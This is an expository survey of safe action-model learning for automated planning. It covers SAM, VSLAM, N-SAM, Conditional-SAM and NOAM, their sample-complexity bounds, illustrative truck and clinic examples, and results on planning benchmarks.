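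Stern and Juba's earlier bound for actions without parameters is

(2 ln d × |A|/ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. It grows slightly faster than linearly in the number of actions, because the proof separately ensures that every commonly used action appears in the records. The proof also overlooks the possibility that an action has no requirement for a variable. Correcting this replaces ln d with ln(d + 1) and leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

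These guarantees concern solvable problems, but when the planner finds no plan, it may be unclear whether one exists. Suppose 90 percent of new problems are solvable and the planner solves 95 percent of those. It then fails on 14.5 percent of all problems, and 31 percent of those failures are on solvable ones. Reducing that share to 5 percent would require lowering ε from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, which takes eight to nine times as many trajectories. If the records come from a person or program that could solve only some of the solvable problems, the guarantee covers only the problems that source could have solved.

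On standard benchmarks, SAM needs far less data than the bound suggests. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, giving it one transition at a time until it had learned the true model. It needed only one trajectory in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, a parking puzzle. In a floor-painting domain with two robots and a five-by-four floor, SAM needed 16 transitions, while FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, needed 52. The bound must hold for even the least helpful distribution of problems, whereas one ordinary plan may use the same action many times in different states. These benchmarks are also easy for a lifted learner because few fluents can apply to an action's parameters.

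### Why no provably safe model permits more

SAM produces one model, whereas Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, keeps track of every model that fits the records. It uses a lower and an upper boundary for each action's preconditions, as in the drug example, and another pair for its effects. The lower boundary for effects contains every literal that became true in at least one record. The upper boundary contains every literal that was true after the action in all the records.

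Before any records arrive, the truck has 65,536 possible combinations of preconditions and effects, including contradictory ones. After two drives, the preconditions can be any subset of "at depot", "not at shop" and "engine warm", which gives eight possibilities. The effects certainly include "not at depot" and "at shop", and may include "engine warm", which gives two possibilities. Any of the eight sets of preconditions can go with either set of effects, so 16 models remain.

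SAM's model lies at the pessimistic end of this version space. Its preconditions are the literals that were true before the action in every record, and its effects are all the observed changes. Aineto and Scala prove that the records do not guarantee the safety of any model that permits more transitions.

A transition is certain only if all the remaining models permit it, so a provably safe model can permit at most the transitions that they all permit. SAM's model permits exactly these transitions. It permits no others, by the argument about missed effects, and it permits all of these because it is itself one of the remaining models.

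In the truck example, one of the 16 models requires a warm engine for the drive, and the records fit that model as well as they fit the true one. A bolder learner might allow the drive with a cold engine, which would fail if the warm-engine model were correct.

SAM's model is guaranteed to be at least as strong as another safe model only if the records prove that other model safe. The true model is safe and usually permits more than SAM's, so a learner could do better by a lucky guess. Juba and colleagues' theorem says that SAM's model is at least as strong as any safe model that fits the records, which is too broad if read literally. Their introduction correctly limits the claim to models that the records prove safe.

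### The optimistic boundary

The other end of the version space gives a complete model. It permits an action wherever at least one remaining model does, and predicts every result that at least one of them predicts. Aineto and Scala prove that no model that permits fewer transitions is guaranteed to be complete.

A complete model needs a richer notation than a safe one. Suppose a drive from the depot to the shop fails when the truck is already at the shop with a warm engine. It could have failed because the truck wasn't at the depot or because it was already at the shop. The complete model therefore permits the drive if the truck is at the depot or not at the shop. If the engine is cold, the model gives two possible results, a warm engine or a cold one.

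As in the drug example, the upper boundary for preconditions can't narrow without failures. When the two boundaries meet, VSLAM has identified the true model. If no model fits the records, it can report that either a record is wrong or the true model was never among its candidates.

Aineto and Scala tested both models in four planning domains: stacking blocks, driving deliveries, operating a lift and scheduling satellites. They gave the actions extra parameters because in the original domains new successful examples stopped appearing after the second problem. For each domain they solved 20 random problems and used every step of the solutions as a successful example. They collected failures by trying random actions in the states along the way. They used half of the examples for learning and half for testing.

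They scored each model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of permitted test examples that are real transitions, and recall is the share of real transitions that the model permits. A safe model always has perfect precision, and a complete model always has perfect recall. The complete model usually scored higher at first, but the safe model usually overtook it as examples accumulated. The safe model did better in the blocks domain, where failures outnumbered successes by about thirteen to one. Many failures suggest strict preconditions, so the true model was closer to the pessimistic boundary. The complete model did better in the lift and satellite domains, where the ratio was below three to one.

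F1 penalizes wrong permissions and wrong refusals in much the same way. A safe model that permits 60 percent of the real transitions scores 0.75. A complete model also scores 0.75 if 60 percent of the steps it permits are real, but the other 40 percent would fail. The complete model's higher early score is therefore no reason for a cautious agent to act on it. The agent could still use the complete model to rule out goals, since any goal that is unreachable in that model is unreachable in reality.

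### Conditions with numbers

Many actions depend on quantities such as fuel, weight or dose. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an action's numeric preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, such as "at least one worker" or "fuel plus cargo at most 100". If an action works at two points, each a set of values for these quantities, it also works everywhere on the straight line between them, because any linear inequality that holds at both ends holds in between. The action is therefore certain to work anywhere in the convex hull of the points where it has succeeded. The paper's algorithm, N-SAM, uses this hull as the numeric precondition.

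With n quantities, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 successes that don't all lie on the same flat surface. Otherwise, the hull has no volume and the algorithm leaves the action out. An improved version, N-SAM*, permits the action anywhere in the hull even if it has no volume, so a single success makes the action available in that one state.

One example is moving a worker between two neighbouring farms, which requires only one worker on the first farm. The three recorded quantities are the number of workers on each farm and the cost so far. The action has succeeded three times, always with nobody on the second farm: with 2 workers on the first farm at a cost of 1, with 1 worker at a cost of 1, and with 11 workers at a cost of 0. N-SAM rejects the action because it needs four successes when there are three quantities. N-SAM* permits it within a thin triangle of values. The second farm must be empty,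 and with five workers on the first farm, the cost must be between 0.60 and about 0.67. N-SAM* therefore forbids the move with five workers and a cost of 1, even though the move would work.

The learner models an action's effects by fitting linear equations to the observed changes. A precondition can prevent a wrong equation from causing errors by excluding the states where the equation fails. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Minecraft, where crafting sticks adds four to the player's stock. The player had no sticks in any training example, so the learner inferred that crafting sets the stock to four. The safe model is still correct wherever it applies, because it permits crafting only when the stock is zero. The optimistic model in the same system has no such condition, so for a player with two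 sticks it predicts four instead of six.

### Why failures don't help

The 2026 paper also proves that failed attempts can't extend the safe precondition. For any state outside the convex hull of the successes, some linear inequality holds for every success but not for that state. Each recorded failure can be separated from the successes in the same way. Together, these inequalities form a possible precondition that fits every success and every failure but forbids the action in that state. Since this could be the true precondition, no safe model may permit the action there. The best safe precondition is therefore the hull of the successes, however many failures the learner has seen.

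The proof works because a precondition may contain any number of inequalities. Suppose a drug works at 5 milligrams and fails at 3. If the clinic knows that there is only one limit, the failure shows that it is a lower limit, so a dose of 8 is certain to work. If there could also be an upper limit, it might be anywhere from 5 upwards, so only a dose of 5 is certain to work. Preconditions made of literals are like the case with two limits, so SAM ignores failures without ruling out any action that is certain to work.

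Failures do show where an attempt would be pointless. If the drug works at 5 and 8 milligrams and fails at 10, it must also fail at 12, because otherwise it would work everywhere between 8 and 12, including at 10. Mordoch and colleagues use this inference to choose experiments for an agent that is allowed to explore, and use failures to narrow its optimistic model.

What a safe agent can do therefore depends on where its observed successes lie, and even many successes may not help it with new problems. Suppose a truck can make a trip if its fuel is at least what the trip requires, and drivers always add a margin that grows faster than the length of the trip. On a graph of fuel against the amount required, their trips lie on a curve that bends steadily in one direction. No point on such a curve is in the convex hull of other points on it, so a safe learner refuses every trip of a new length,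 however many trips it has seen. Mordoch and colleagues use an older result on learning from positive examples to show that, even for a single inequality between two quantities, no fixed number of trajectories guarantees that a safe learner will solve most problems.

The difficulty disappears if each inequality involves only one quantity. The safe precondition is then a box that extends from the lowest to the highest value of each quantity observed in a success. With two quantities, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) random successes are enough for the box to cover all but a fraction ε of further successes with probability 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 5 percent, that is 351 successes. In the fuel example, recording the spare fuel as a single number would be enough, but someone has to know in advance that this is the number that matters.

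An agent that follows its safe model can't produce the successes needed to expand what the model permits, so those have to come from people or programs that act outside it. For example, if a truck's learned model permits driving only with a warm engine and every driver follows it, nobody will find out that the truck can also be driven with a cold one.

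## Why conditional effects multiply the data required

SAM assumes that an action has the same effects every time. The flu medicine breaks this assumption because it causes a reaction only in patients with the rare blood type. Suppose the records contain one patient who had a reaction and one who didn't. SAM adds the reaction to the medicine's effects because it appeared in a record, so it predicts a reaction in patients with either blood type.

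One remedy is to split the medicine into two actions, one for each blood type, and learn them separately. But this requires someone who already knows that blood type matters. It can also require too many actions, since one with ten conditional effects that depend on ten different fluents would need 1,024 versions. Mordoch and colleagues instead extend SAM to infer the antecedents from the records. Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, was the first to learn safe action models with conditional effects.

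### Narrowing down the cause

Conditional-SAM relies on three assumptions. The records must be complete and free of errors. For any one action, each literal can have only one antecedent, so two separate conditions can't both cause the same effect. And no antecedent can contain more than n literals, a limit that a person sets in advance.

Like SAM, the algorithm keeps a list of possible preconditions and a list of observed effects for each action. For each literal that the action might make true, it also keeps a set of candidate antecedents. At first this set contains every conjunction of up to n literals, including the empty one, which would mean that the effect always occurs. The algorithm then applies four rules to each record. Two are SAM's rules for deleting preconditions and adding effects. The other two narrow down the candidate antecedents:

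- If a literal was false after the action, no conjunction that held before the action is its antecedent.
- If a literal was false before the action and true after it, its antecedent must have held before the action, so the algorithm discards every conjunction that didn't.

Only the last rule needs the assumption that each literal has a single antecedent.

Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an example that has three unnamed literals. In the clinic, these could be that the patient has a reaction, has the rare blood type, and is short of sleep. With n = 1, there are seven candidates for the cause of a reaction: the three literals, their negations, and the empty conjunction ("always"). Four case notes are enough to reach the situation in the example:

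| Patient before the medicine | After it | Candidate causes of a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Always, reaction, no reaction, rare type, common type, short of sleep, rested |
| No reaction, rare type, short of sleep | Reaction | Always, no reaction, rare type, short of sleep |
| No reaction, common type, rested | No reaction | Rare type, short of sleep |
| Reaction, common type, short of sleep | Reaction | Rare type, short of sleep |
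| Reaction, rare type, rested | Reaction | Rare type, short of sleep |

The last two patients already had a reaction, so their records provide no evidence about its cause. They are still useful because the algorithm has to learn from the records that a medicine can't change someone's blood type, and these two patients complete the evidence. They also show that a patient who has a reaction can take the medicine.

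### Acting when the candidates agree

Either of the two remaining candidates could be the real cause, so Conditional-SAM adds a condition to the medicine's preconditions. It permits the medicine if the patient already has a reaction, if neither candidate holds, or if both do.

| Patient before the medicine | Outcome if blood type is the cause | Outcome if lack of sleep is the cause | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
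| Already has a reaction (four states) | Reaction | Reaction | Yes |
| No reaction, common type, rested | No reaction | No reaction | Yes |
| No reaction, rare type, short of sleep | Reaction | Reaction | Yes |
| No reaction, rare type, rested | Reaction | No reaction | No |
| No reaction, common type, short of sleep | No reaction | Reaction | No |

The model permits the medicine in six of the eight states. One record from either of the other two states would identify the cause, and the algorithm could then permit the medicine in all eight.

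If no patient in the records had developed a reaction, the medicine might never cause one, so the algorithm could not predict a reaction even when both candidates were present. When it has never seen an effect, the algorithm therefore permits the action only if the literal is already true or no candidate holds.

The safety proof relies on the four rules never discarding a true precondition or antecedent. When the learned model permits an action, there are two cases for a literal that is false beforehand. If no candidate holds, the true antecedent doesn't hold either, so the literal stays false, as the model predicts. If all the candidates hold and the effect has appeared before, the true antecedent is among them, so the literal becomes true, as predicted. A literal that is true beforehand can change only if its negation becomes true, and the condition for the negation covers that case. Every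 fluent therefore ends up with the predicted value.

The learned preconditions contain "or", while the true ones are a plain list of literals. Mordoch and colleagues point out that the safe model can therefore have a form they rule out for the true model.

### The number of trajectories

As with SAM, the amount of data affects only how many problems the planner can solve. Let |F| be the number of fluents and |A| the number of actions, and suppose the recorded and new problems come from the same distribution. Mordoch and colleagues prove that

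(1/ε) × (|F||A| ln 3 + 2|F||A| ln 2 × (2|F|e/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ))

trajectories are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model then permits a plan for all but a fraction ε of new problems. Here e is about 2.718, and the factor (2|F|e/n)ⁿ is a convenient overestimate of the number of candidate antecedents for one literal.

With twenty fluents and n = 2, the 801 candidates are the empty conjunction, 40 single literals and 760 pairs. The table shows the data required for five actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the exact number of candidates instead of the overestimate.

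| n | Candidates per literal | Trajectories, from the theorem | Trajectories, from the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 152,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 801 | 4.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 9,921 | 66 million | 14 million |

The terms that don't involve antecedents come to only about 1,130 trajectories. SAM's bound for the same number of fluents and actions is about 2,230.

The proof starts from a plan that the learned model would block. If a record of that plan arrives, the algorithm always learns from the blocked step by deleting a precondition, discarding a candidate, or observing an effect for the first time. The rest of the proof works as it does for SAM, with the number of possible lists in place of the number of possible models. Each candidate can be present or absent, so 801 candidates allow 2⁸⁰¹ lists for each literal and action. The data required grows with the logarithm of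 this number, and therefore in proportion to the number of candidates.

Conditional effects require much more data because SAM's one-sided certainty is no longer enough. To permit an action with a conditional effect, Conditional-SAM must also determine whether the effect will occur, so it has to identify with certainty both the states where it will and the states where it won't.

### Why no safe learner can avoid the cost

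Mordoch and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a set of problems designed to be hard for any safe learner. With n = 2 and twenty fluents, one such problem could describe a clinic with five drugs, each of which permanently raises one hormone. The fluents are the five hormone levels, seven risk factors and eight symptoms. Every patient has exactly two risk factors and all but one of the symptoms. The task is to raise one hormone without raising the others or causing the missing symptom.

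Suppose a new patient needs a certain drug, and no patient in the records who took it had both the same missing symptom and the same pair of risk factors. The drug might cause that symptom in people with that pair. None of the records rules this out:

- Patients who took a different drug provide no evidence about this one.
- Patients with a different pair lacked at least one of the two risk factors.
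- Patients with the same pair already had the symptom, so the drug couldn't visibly cause it.

A safe learner therefore has to withhold the drug, and no other drug raises the right hormone. The learner has to see each of the 840 combinations separately (5 drugs × 8 possible missing symptoms × 21 pairs of risk factors).

In the proof, only a fraction 4ε of problems require a drug, which is 40 percent for ε = 0.1. For the rest, the right plan is to do nothing. To fail on at most 10 percent of all problems, the learner must be able to treat three quarters of the 840 combinations, or 630. Since only 40 percent of trajectories include a drug, seeing 630 combinations takes 1,575 trajectories on average, even if no combination repeats.

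In general, the number of trajectories must be at least a constant times

(1/ε) × (|F||A| × (|F|/3n)ⁿ + log(1/δ)).

This is the formula in the published theorem, but Mordoch and colleagues' full proof contains two slips. It counts (|F| − |A|)/3 flags, which correspond to the risk factors, although the construction has (|F| − |A|)/2, and it drops n from the last line. Correcting both gives the published formula.

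None of the five drugs in this example has a conditional effect, and the learner needs the data only because it has to allow for one. The upper bound depends on the maximum antecedent size, n, not on the number of conditional effects. If a designer sets n = 2 because one action needs it, the learner has to rule out 801 candidate antecedents for every literal of every action.

### What "asymptotically optimal" leaves open

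Mordoch and colleagues call their bound asymptotically optimal for any fixed n because the upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to |F|ⁿ⁺¹|A|/ε as the number of fluents increases. No safe learner can therefore improve on this rate in the worst case. With n = 2, for example, doubling the number of fluents multiplies both bounds by about eight.

Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the number of trajectories required is still (6e)ⁿ, or about 16ⁿ, times the lower bound. That is a factor of about 270 for n = 2 and 4,300 for n = 3. Part of this gap comes from approximating the number of combinations. If both bounds use exact counts, the factor falls to between 4ⁿ and 6ⁿ when there are many fluents. For five actions, twenty fluents and n = 2, the true worst-case requirement is between roughly 1,600 and 1.1 million trajectories.

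The lower bound also becomes uninformative for long antecedents. When n reaches a third of the number of fluents, the factor (|F|/3n)ⁿ is only 1. But a learner that allows longer antecedents still has to rule out all the shorter ones, so its task can't have become easier.

Both bounds are for the least helpful distribution of problems, and more varied records can make learning much faster. Suppose none of the five actions has any preconditions, and each record is equally likely to start from any of the 1,048,576 states. With n = 2, each record of an action has at least a one in eight chance of ruling out any given false candidate for that action, ignoring candidates that don't affect the outcome. There are 5 × 40 × 801 = 160,200 candidates, and 113 records of each action are enough to rule out all the false ones with 95 percent probability. The clinic example is hard because most patients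 are similar, so each record tests very few new combinations.

### Several causes for one effect

The assumption of a single antecedent fails if the rare blood type and lack of sleep can each cause a reaction. After the four case notes above, this explanation fits the records just as well as the other two explanations. If a rested patient with the rare type then has a reaction, the single-antecedent assumption implies that blood type is the only cause, and the clinic can treat sleep-deprived patients with the common type. Without that assumption, lack of sleep could be a second cause, so the clinic still has to refuse them.

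Mordoch and colleagues describe how to adapt the algorithm to effects with several alternative causes. The adapted version drops the rule that assumes a single antecedent and considers conditions joined by "or" as well as "and". If any of twenty fluents, or its negation, could trigger a reaction on its own, there are 3²⁰ possible sets of causes, or about 3.5 billion. They left this version for future work, citing its "prohibitive complexity". The benchmark domains available to them contained no effects with alternative causes.

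### An unknown limit on antecedents

Conditional-SAM can make wrong predictions if n is too small. Suppose the medicine causes a reaction only in patients who have the rare type and are short of sleep, but n is set to 1. One rested patient with the rare type takes it without a reaction, and so does one sleep-deprived patient with the common type. These two records rule out every single-literal cause, so the algorithm treats the medicine as never causing a reaction and permits it for a patient with both risk factors.

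A record of such a patient would reveal the problem, because the reaction would have no candidate causes left. But the published algorithm skips any literal without candidates, so it would keep predicting no reaction. Someone would have to add a check for this case.

Setting n too high is safe but requires much more data. By the theorem, raising n from 1 to 2 multiplies the data required by 27, and raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies it by another 16.

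Some learners don't need a preset limit on how many features can affect an outcome. *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (2017) mentions one, a reinforcement learning algorithm called LSE-RMax. Jewett and colleagues' method starts with short antecedents and adds literals only when the records contradict the simpler explanations. It has no safety guarantee, and a cautious agent couldn't rely on the same approach, because a short antecedent can fit every record until a contradiction arrives, and that contradiction may be the accident the agent was supposed to prevent.

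### Effects on every object of a type

Some actions affect objects that aren't among their parameters. In Miconic, a benchmark domain about lifts, the stop action's only parameter is the floor, but its effects cover every passenger. Anyone aboard whose destination is that floor gets out.

Mordoch and colleagues handle such actions by adding a variable that stands for any passenger. The candidate antecedents can then include conditions such as "this passenger is aboard" and "this passenger's destination is this floor". A person has to fix the number of these variables in advance, because the number of possible variables grows exponentially with the number of parameters a fluent can have. They note that effects with more than two such variables are rare.

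This helps learning because a single stop tests the rules on every passenger at once. If twenty people are in the building and one is a counterexample to a candidate rule, the algorithm can discard that rule for all of them. But the learned precondition must also hold for every passenger. If the model can predict what will happen to 98 percent of passengers, and its gaps are independent across passengers, the precondition for a stop with twenty passengers is met only about 67 percent of the time.

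The variables also increase the number of candidates. In Nurikabe, a domain based on a tile puzzle, some effects have antecedents of three literals. Jewett and colleagues counted 637,000 hypotheses for Conditional-SAM in this domain with n = 3.

### Identifying the whole action

In an earlier paper, *Learning to Act*, Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2017) ask when a learner can be certain that it has found the complete true model. They study learners that may announce a model only once and must be right. They assume that an agent can attempt any action in any state, so trying to open a locked door changes nothing.

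For an action without conditional effects, two well-chosen experiments are enough to learn what it does. Taking the action in a state where every fluent is false reveals everything it makes true, and taking it in a state where every fluent is true reveals everything it makes false. If the learner can't choose the states, it may need 524,289 different observations when there are twenty fluents. The first 524,288 could cover every state in which a certain fluent is already true, and none of these would show whether the action makes that fluent true.

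Choosing the experiments doesn't reduce the data needed to learn conditional effects. Even if the learner has seen every state except one, the action might do something different in that one, so it has to see all 1,048,576 states to complete the model. A safe learner can act before then in states where the outcome is already certain, but without a limit on the size of antecedents, those are mostly the states it has already seen.

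Bolander and Gierasimczuk also consider a learner that knows an upper limit j on how many fluents can influence the action's outcome. This learner has to see every combination of 2j + 1 literals, because two rival explanations can each involve j fluents, and the learner has to compare them in a state where both apply and the fluent they disagree about has a suitable value. With twenty fluents and j = 2, there are 496,128 combinations of five literals. Each state contains 15,504 of them, so varied observations can cover them all in far fewer than 496,128 states.

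The limit j is stricter than Conditional-SAM's n because it counts all the fluents that influence any part of the outcome, whereas n applies to each effect separately. An action with ten effects that each depend on a different fluent has n = 1 but j = 10. Then 2j + 1 is 21, which is more than the number of fluents, so Bolander and Gierasimczuk's learner has to see every state. Conditional-SAM has to consider only 41 candidates for each literal.

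### Knowledge that reduces the requirement

Since the bound grows with the number of candidates, reliably excluding some of them in advance reduces the data required. The most useful information is which fluents can influence each effect. Suppose an expert can name the only four fluents that can influence each effect. With n = 2, this leaves 33 candidates instead of 801, and the bound based on exact counts falls from 1.1 million trajectories to under 50,000. The expert may also know that each action can change only three fluents. For example, an action might change whether the patient has a reaction, but not the patient's blood type. The bound then falls to about 8,000.

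The limit n could also differ between actions. If only one of the five actions can have conditional effects, with antecedents of up to two literals, the same calculation gives about 225,000 trajectories.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when an agent doesn't know which features of the current state influence the next one. In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, Diuk, Li and Leffler analyse a KWIK algorithm that chooses between several learners, and they give a matching lower bound. If two of twenty yes-or-no features matter, the agent needs a learner for each of the 190 possible pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values. According to *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, an agent that doesn't know the right pair needs enough data for all 190 learners, while one that does needs data only for the four combinations.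 Multiplying 190 by 4 gives 760, the number of two-literal antecedents that Conditional-SAM has to consider.

Descriptions with parameters also provide structure. In a building with twenty passengers and ten floors, Miconic needs 450 fluents to record where the lift is and each passenger's origin, destination and status. If an antecedent could combine any two of these, each effect would have about 405,000 candidate antecedents. But if the same rule applies to every passenger, and can involve only that passenger and the floor where the lift stops, there are five relevant fluents and 51 candidates, even in a larger building.

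Jewett and colleagues make a related assumption, which they call locality. Under this assumption, an action can affect an object outside its parameters only if a chain of relationships connects that object to one of the parameters. For example, a robot that wipes a plate may knock over a can because the can is on the plate. With locality, the learner does not have to consider every object in the room.

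Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, use a different restriction for actions with random outcomes. Each action has a small number of possible sets of effects, and each set can change any number of fluents. If the number of sets is bounded by a constant, their safe learner needs only polynomially many examples. Earlier work had assumed that effects on different fluents were independent, whereas this restriction allows an action that either changes several fluents together or changes none.

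All this knowledge has to be correct. If the expert's list of four fluents leaves out the real cause of an effect, the learner may become certain of a false explanation, just as it can when n is too small.

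## What caution costs in planning experiments

In the worst case Conditional-SAM needs millions of trajectories, but Mordoch and colleagues tested it with at most 100 per domain. They chose six standard benchmark domains that meet its assumptions and generated random problems in each. To produce the trajectories, they ran two planners, Fast Downward and Fast Forward, on these problems with the true action models and a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The planners solved only 52 problems in Nurikabe, the tile puzzle, so that dataset is smaller.

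The tests used five-fold cross-validation. The algorithm learned from four fifths of the data, the planners tried to solve the remaining problems with the learned model, and the procedure ran five times with different splits. The table shows the results for the largest training sets, using the better of the two planners in each domain. The figures for problems are percentages.

| Domain | Task | Solved | Timed out | Ran out of computing resources | Precondition recall |
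|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Taking images from orbit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Maintenance | Scheduling aircraft mechanics | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Miconic | Running a lift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| CityCar | Managing roads and traffic | 25 | 75 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Briefcase | Carrying objects between places | 16 | 25 | 59 | 1.00 |
| Nurikabe | Solving a tile puzzle | 0 | – | – | – |

The paper's text gives 19 percent for Briefcase. In Maintenance, which has only one action, a single trajectory was enough to solve every test problem. Wherever the paper reports recall, the learned model permitted at least 99 percent of the uses of an action that work. The planners didn't declare any test problem unsolvable, but in CityCar and Briefcase they ran out of time or computing resources instead.

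### How a nearly correct model defeats a planner

A learned model can permit the right steps but describe them in a way that is too complex for a planner to handle. Mordoch and colleagues suspect that the learned preconditions cause this problem. When the cause of an effect is still uncertain, the preconditions include a condition with three alternatives, and this condition may have to hold for every object of a type. If a planner creates a separate version of the action for each combination of alternatives, twenty objects produce 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. A planner that avoids this expansion still has to check the condition for all twenty objects whenever it considers the action.

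Such conditions can stay in the model forever without lowering recall. Suppose a truck is always either at the depot or at the shop. "At the depot" and "not at the shop" then hold in the same states, so it is impossible to tell from any record which of them causes an effect. The learned precondition requires that both hold or neither does. This is always true, so it never blocks a step that would work, but the planner still has to check it.

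In CityCar, the planners solved fewer test problems when Conditional-SAM had more data to learn from. The model learned from one trajectory didn't yet include the action of destroying a road, which has effects on objects outside its parameters. Once Conditional-SAM had learned that action, the planners timed out more often.

Jewett and colleagues later found more direct evidence in the same domain. A planner solved some CityCar tasks with a model that had minimal preconditions, but timed out on them when the same model had safe, overly strict ones. They also ran Conditional-SAM on only 100 recorded actions per domain. The model it learned for Nurikabe had perfect recall on their test data but solved no tasks, while the one for Satellite had 80 percent recall and solved them all.

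### A safe and an optimistic model from the same experience

In 2026 Mordoch and colleagues published NOAM, which learns a safe model and an optimistic model side by side in domains where actions involve quantities such as fuel or stock. N-SAM* learns the safe model from past successes. The optimistic model estimates the boundaries between past successes and failures and permits everything on the successful side, so it can wrongly permit some uses of an action and wrongly forbid others.

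They tested NOAM in nine domains, with 100 problems each. At least one of two planners had solved each problem with the true model, so all the problems were solvable. The agent worked through 80 problems while learning, and the planners then tried to solve the other 20 with each learned model. As before, the results are averages over five splits. In the table, "refused" means that the planner declared a problem unsolvable, and "failed" means that the plan contained an action the agent couldn't really take. All figures except recall are percentages of the test problems.

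| Domain | Recall, safe | Recall, optimistic | Safe: solved | Safe: refused | Safe: timed out | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: timed out | Optimistic: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.79 | 0.98 | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Depots | 0.24 | 0.99 | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 0.52 | 1.00 | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 0.41 | 0.83 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 5 |
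| Pogo | 0.36 | 0.93 | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Rovers | 0.68 | 0.99 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Sailing | 0.73 | 0.95 | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Satellite | 0.07 | 0.97 | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Sword | 0.22 | 0.96 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 |

The safe model solved an average of 71 percent of the problems across the nine domains, and the optimistic model solved 80 percent. The optimistic model did better in four domains and the safe model did better in another four, though the safe model's lead was small in two of them, Farmland and Sword.

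No plan from the safe model contained an action that the agent couldn't take. In Farmland, however, rounding caused plans for 4 percent of the problems to miss a numeric goal, and this happened with both models. The guarantee that a safe plan reaches its goal assumes exact arithmetic.

Recall is again a poor guide to how many problems a model can solve. In Sword, a Minecraft task, the safe model permitted only 22 percent of the uses that work, yet the planners solved 96 percent of the problems. In Rovers it permitted 68 percent, and the planners solved half. A planner needs only one permitted route to the goal, so it can still succeed when the model forbids most of what is possible, but it fails if the model forbids a step that every route needs.

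The optimistic model's worst result was in Pogo, where the agent has to craft a pogo stick in Minecraft. There, 76 percent of its plans failed, although its precision was 1.00 to two decimal places, so practically every use it permitted in the evaluation data worked. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 0.5 percent per step, plans would need to be about 285 steps long to fail that often.

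A more likely explanation is that the model's errors come up more often in planning than in the evaluation data. That data came from correct plans and random actions, whereas a planner searches a huge number of action sequences for one that reaches the goal. If the model wrongly permits a shortcut, such as crafting something without enough materials, the search tends to find it. A false permission that is very rare in a random sample can therefore appear in most plans.

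### Refusals and timeouts

A planner using the safe model can fail to solve a problem in two ways. Sometimes the model rules out every route to the goal, so the planner refuses the problem. Other times the model is so complicated that the planner runs out of time before finding a route, if one exists. Across the nine domains, the planner refuses 10 percent of the problems and times out on 19 percent, so timeouts cause about two thirds of these failures.

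The refusals are mostly in Rovers, Pogo and Satellite. Mordoch and colleagues show how they can arise in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and send back data. In tests with recorded plans, every rover that transmitted rock data happened to carry equipment for soil analysis. The safe learner therefore required this equipment for transmitting rock data, although it has nothing to do with the task. A single record of a rover transmitting rock data without the equipment would remove this requirement. But Rovers has 26 kinds of fluent, and up to 88 literals could be preconditions of a single action, so the learner needs records that rule out many such coincidences.

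Nearly all the timeouts are in Satellite, Driverlog, Sailing and Depots. In Driverlog, the true actions have no numeric preconditions, but the learner can't assume that. It confines each action to the convex hull of the quantities it has seen, and the planner has to check every face of that hull. The number of faces can grow quickly with the number of successes. For an action with two quantities, 80 successes can produce a hull with up to 80 sides. Actions in Driverlog have up to six quantities, and the same 80 successes can then produce up to 76,000 faces.

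More successes enlarge the hull and can reduce refusals, but they can also make the model harder to plan with. In Driverlog, as in CityCar, additional data made the safe model more permissive but less useful to the planner. The safe model's success rate in Driverlog rose at first and then fell during training, and the NOAM paper suggests the model's growing complexity as a possible cause.

Caution doesn't explain every timeout, because the planner also timed out with the optimistic model, on 27 percent of the Satellite problems and 20 percent of the Sailing problems. With the safe model, the timeout rate was higher by 47 percentage points in Driverlog, 34 in Satellite, 22 in Depots and 9 in Sailing. Some of the extra timeouts in Satellite could be refusals that the planner didn't have time to reach. The safe model there permits only 7 percent of the uses that work, and a planner can spend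 all its time searching for a plan that the model doesn't allow. A faster planner would refuse such problems sooner but wouldn't solve them.

A less cautious learner doesn't necessarily avoid either loss. In the tests with recorded plans, Mordoch and colleagues compared N-SAM and N-SAM* with PlanMiner, which learns numeric models without a safety guarantee. PlanMiner mostly did better in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers. But its share of inapplicable plans was 100 percent in Sailing, 75 percent in Farmland, 36 percent in Rovers and 31 percent in Counters. In Zenotravel, a domain about passenger flights, PlanMiner wrongly learned that refuelling adds a full tank to the fuel already there, instead of just filling the tank. The planners classified at least 95 percent of the Zenotravel problems as unsolvable with its model. N-SAM and N-SAM* solved far more of them.

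### Trying the safe model first

NOAM uses both of its models while it learns. It first looks for a plan with the safe model and carries it out if it finds one. Otherwise, it tries a plan from the optimistic model. If that plan fails, or neither model yields a plan, the agent explores until it has taken 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts, preferring actions whose outcome isn't yet certain.

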